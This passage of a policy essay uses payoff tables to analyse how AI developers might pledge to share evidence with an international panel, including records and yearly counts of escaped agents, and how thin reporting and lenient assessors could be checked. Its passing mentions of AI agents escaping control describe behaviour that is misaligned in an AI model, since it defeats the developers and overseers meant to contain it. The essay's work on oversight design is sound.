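### When each developer waits for the other

Even if governments give credit for sharing evidence, a developer may refuse to share unless its rivals do too. Suppose two companies, Alpha and Beta, are deciding whether to give a panel their records of escaped agents. Sharing lowers a company's payoff by 3. A company gains 2 if the other shares, because it can learn from the other's accidents. If both share, each gains another 5, because the panel can compare their records and persuade governments to drop a badly designed rule. The table gives Alpha's payoff first and Beta's second.

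| | Beta shares | Beta withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha shares** | 4, 4 | −3, 2 |
| **Alpha withholds** | 2, −3 | 0, 0 |

Alpha does better by sharing if Beta shares, because it gets 4 instead of 2, but it does better by withholding if Beta withholds. Alpha will share only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that Beta will. Two companies that would both gain from sharing can therefore both withhold if neither is confident enough that the other will share.

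A pledge that takes effect only when both have signed removes this problem. Alpha loses nothing by signing if Beta refuses, and gets 4 instead of 0 if Beta signs too. Economists call this an assurance contract. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of Kickstarter, a website that collects money for a project only if enough people pledge to support it.

The pledge in this example needs no penalties, because a company that broke it would get 2 instead of 4. But if the badly designed rule reduced each company's payoff by only 2, each would get 1 if both shared, and either could get 2 by breaking the pledge. Pledges to slow AI development may have this problem. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a voluntary pledge on speed does not hold.

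Developers' current safety commitments mostly depend on their own models, not on what rivals do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them "if-then commitments" because a company promises to act if its model reaches a set level of capability. A pledge to share confidential evidence could instead depend on rivals, for example by taking effect once five companies have signed.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence would be a natural place to add regulatory credit for sharing evidence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, and it calls for each company to set up controls and audits. The audits should produce some of the evidence a panel wants. However, the accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

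### Where a pledge can fail

The number of developers that must sign a pledge before it takes effect is difficult to set. If a pledge among six developers needs all six, any one of them can block it. If it needs only five, each may hope to be the one that reads the panel's published findings without sharing evidence. The panel could discourage this by giving detailed comparisons only to companies that took part.

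A company can also sign a commitment to share evidence and then share very little. Eight of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published the safety frameworks they had promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says that when one developer weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to do the same.

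Suppose Alpha can cut its reporting cost from 3 to 1 by sending a thin report. If nobody notices, it gets 6 instead of the 4 it gets by being honest. If an auditor notices and the panel expels Alpha before it gains anything, it ends up with −1. Alpha does better by being honest only if the auditor catches at least 29% of thin reports. That should be feasible if the auditor can see the original logs, but a panel that sees only summaries would probably catch fewer.

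Companies also differ in how much they would lose by sharing their records. If Alpha's records would reveal a new training method, sharing them might reduce its payoff by 8, and signing would leave it worse off even if Beta also signed. The companies could agree to share evidence of similar sensitivity instead of the same kinds of files.

A company far ahead of the others is the hardest to attract because it learns little from weaker rivals and could reveal a lot to them. If it gains nothing from Beta's records and loses 6 by sharing its own, it is 1 worse off overall by joining. It might still agree to share incident counts, which would lose it 1. That would leave out the detailed records of the strongest models, which outsiders know least about.

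### The United States and China

An American and a Chinese developer, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, might both be willing to make such a pledge, but they would need both governments' consent to put it into effect. If each company and each government had an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all four would agree would be only 41%. In practice the decisions are linked, since each government would probably insist that the other agree too.

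The United States and the Soviet Union similarly distrusted each other over nuclear tests. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting the size of underground explosions, but they disagreed about how to verify it. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and the next month American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan. Each side could check the other's methods without first trusting its reports. The treaty came into force in 1990, after the two governments agreed on new verification rules.

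AI developers could begin by sharing much less sensitive material, such as the testing standards and incident definitions in Thurnherr's lowest-risk tier. An incident definition must specify, for example, how much damage counts and what it means for an AI system to cause it. Thurnherr's proposal did not cover China, but the same material should be a good starting point there too. The table extends the idea to a possible exchange through an international panel.

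| Stage | What both sides share | What governments would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Definitions of an incident, and results of the same harmless tests on released models | Very little |
| 2 | Yearly numbers of agent runs and escapes | Confirm that the numbers may leave the country |
| 3 | Short accounts of incidents after the company has fixed the fault | Check each account for controlled information |
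| 4 | Original records, which panel members read at the company | Approve the readers and, where necessary, issue licences |

Sharing evidence in stages limits what a company can lose. If Alpha would lose 3 by sharing all its evidence, it can divide the evidence into ten equal parts and stop if Beta fails to send its first part. Alpha would then lose only 0.3. The panel's secretariat could reduce the risk further by keeping each company's file sealed until the other's arrived.

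China could reasonably argue that its developers have already shared more by releasing their model weights, and that the Americans should go first. The Americans could answer that outsiders cannot tell from the weights how often a model misbehaved inside the company. Exchanging incident counts would avoid much of this argument, because neither side publishes them routinely.

False reports would also be harder to detect across borders. American auditors are unlikely to be allowed into DeepSeek's offices, or Chinese auditors into OpenAI's. Each country could have its own testing institute check the figures, but the other country might suspect the institute of protecting domestic companies. A trusted auditor from a third country would be more convincing, if both governments would admit one.

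The dialogue on AI incidents that the US and Chinese governments set up in September 2026 could settle what each will allow. They might prefer to keep the results private, so a panel should ask early for at least the common definitions and yearly totals. Using only one set of tests would be risky, though. Thurnherr warns that too much sharing can produce a research "monoculture", in which every institute misses the same problem.

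### Who grants the credit and who pays the assessor

An international panel cannot lower a fine or accept a test on a regulator's behalf. The OECD's system works because governments bound themselves to accept each other's data. A panel could, however, issue a receipt listing what a developer had sent, when it arrived and whether an auditor had checked it. Each regulator would then decide how much credit to give the receipt under its own law. The receipt should not describe the model as safe, because the developer would be tempted to use that description in advertising. The receipt would also not stop private lawsuits, and protecting developers from those would require a safe harbour.

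Regulatory credit can lead developers to choose lenient assessors. If a good report saves a developer €100 million in fines, an assessor has a strong reason to please the developer that selects and pays it. This has happened in chemical testing, where American officials discovered in the 1970s that Industrial Bio-Test, a laboratory that tested products for many manufacturers, had falsified studies. The scandal helped lead to the quality rules that chemical laboratories now follow.

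Researchers led by the economist Esther Duflo tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

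AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and the panel or a group of regulators could assign the assessors. Random assignment would be difficult at first, because few organisations can examine a frontier model and some of them sell other services to the developers. Gekker and colleagues, some of whom work for companies that sell audits, disclosed their conflicts of interest to readers and peer reviewers. An assessor whose report can reduce a fine should disclose its conflicts at least as fully, and should not sell the developer anything else during the assessment.
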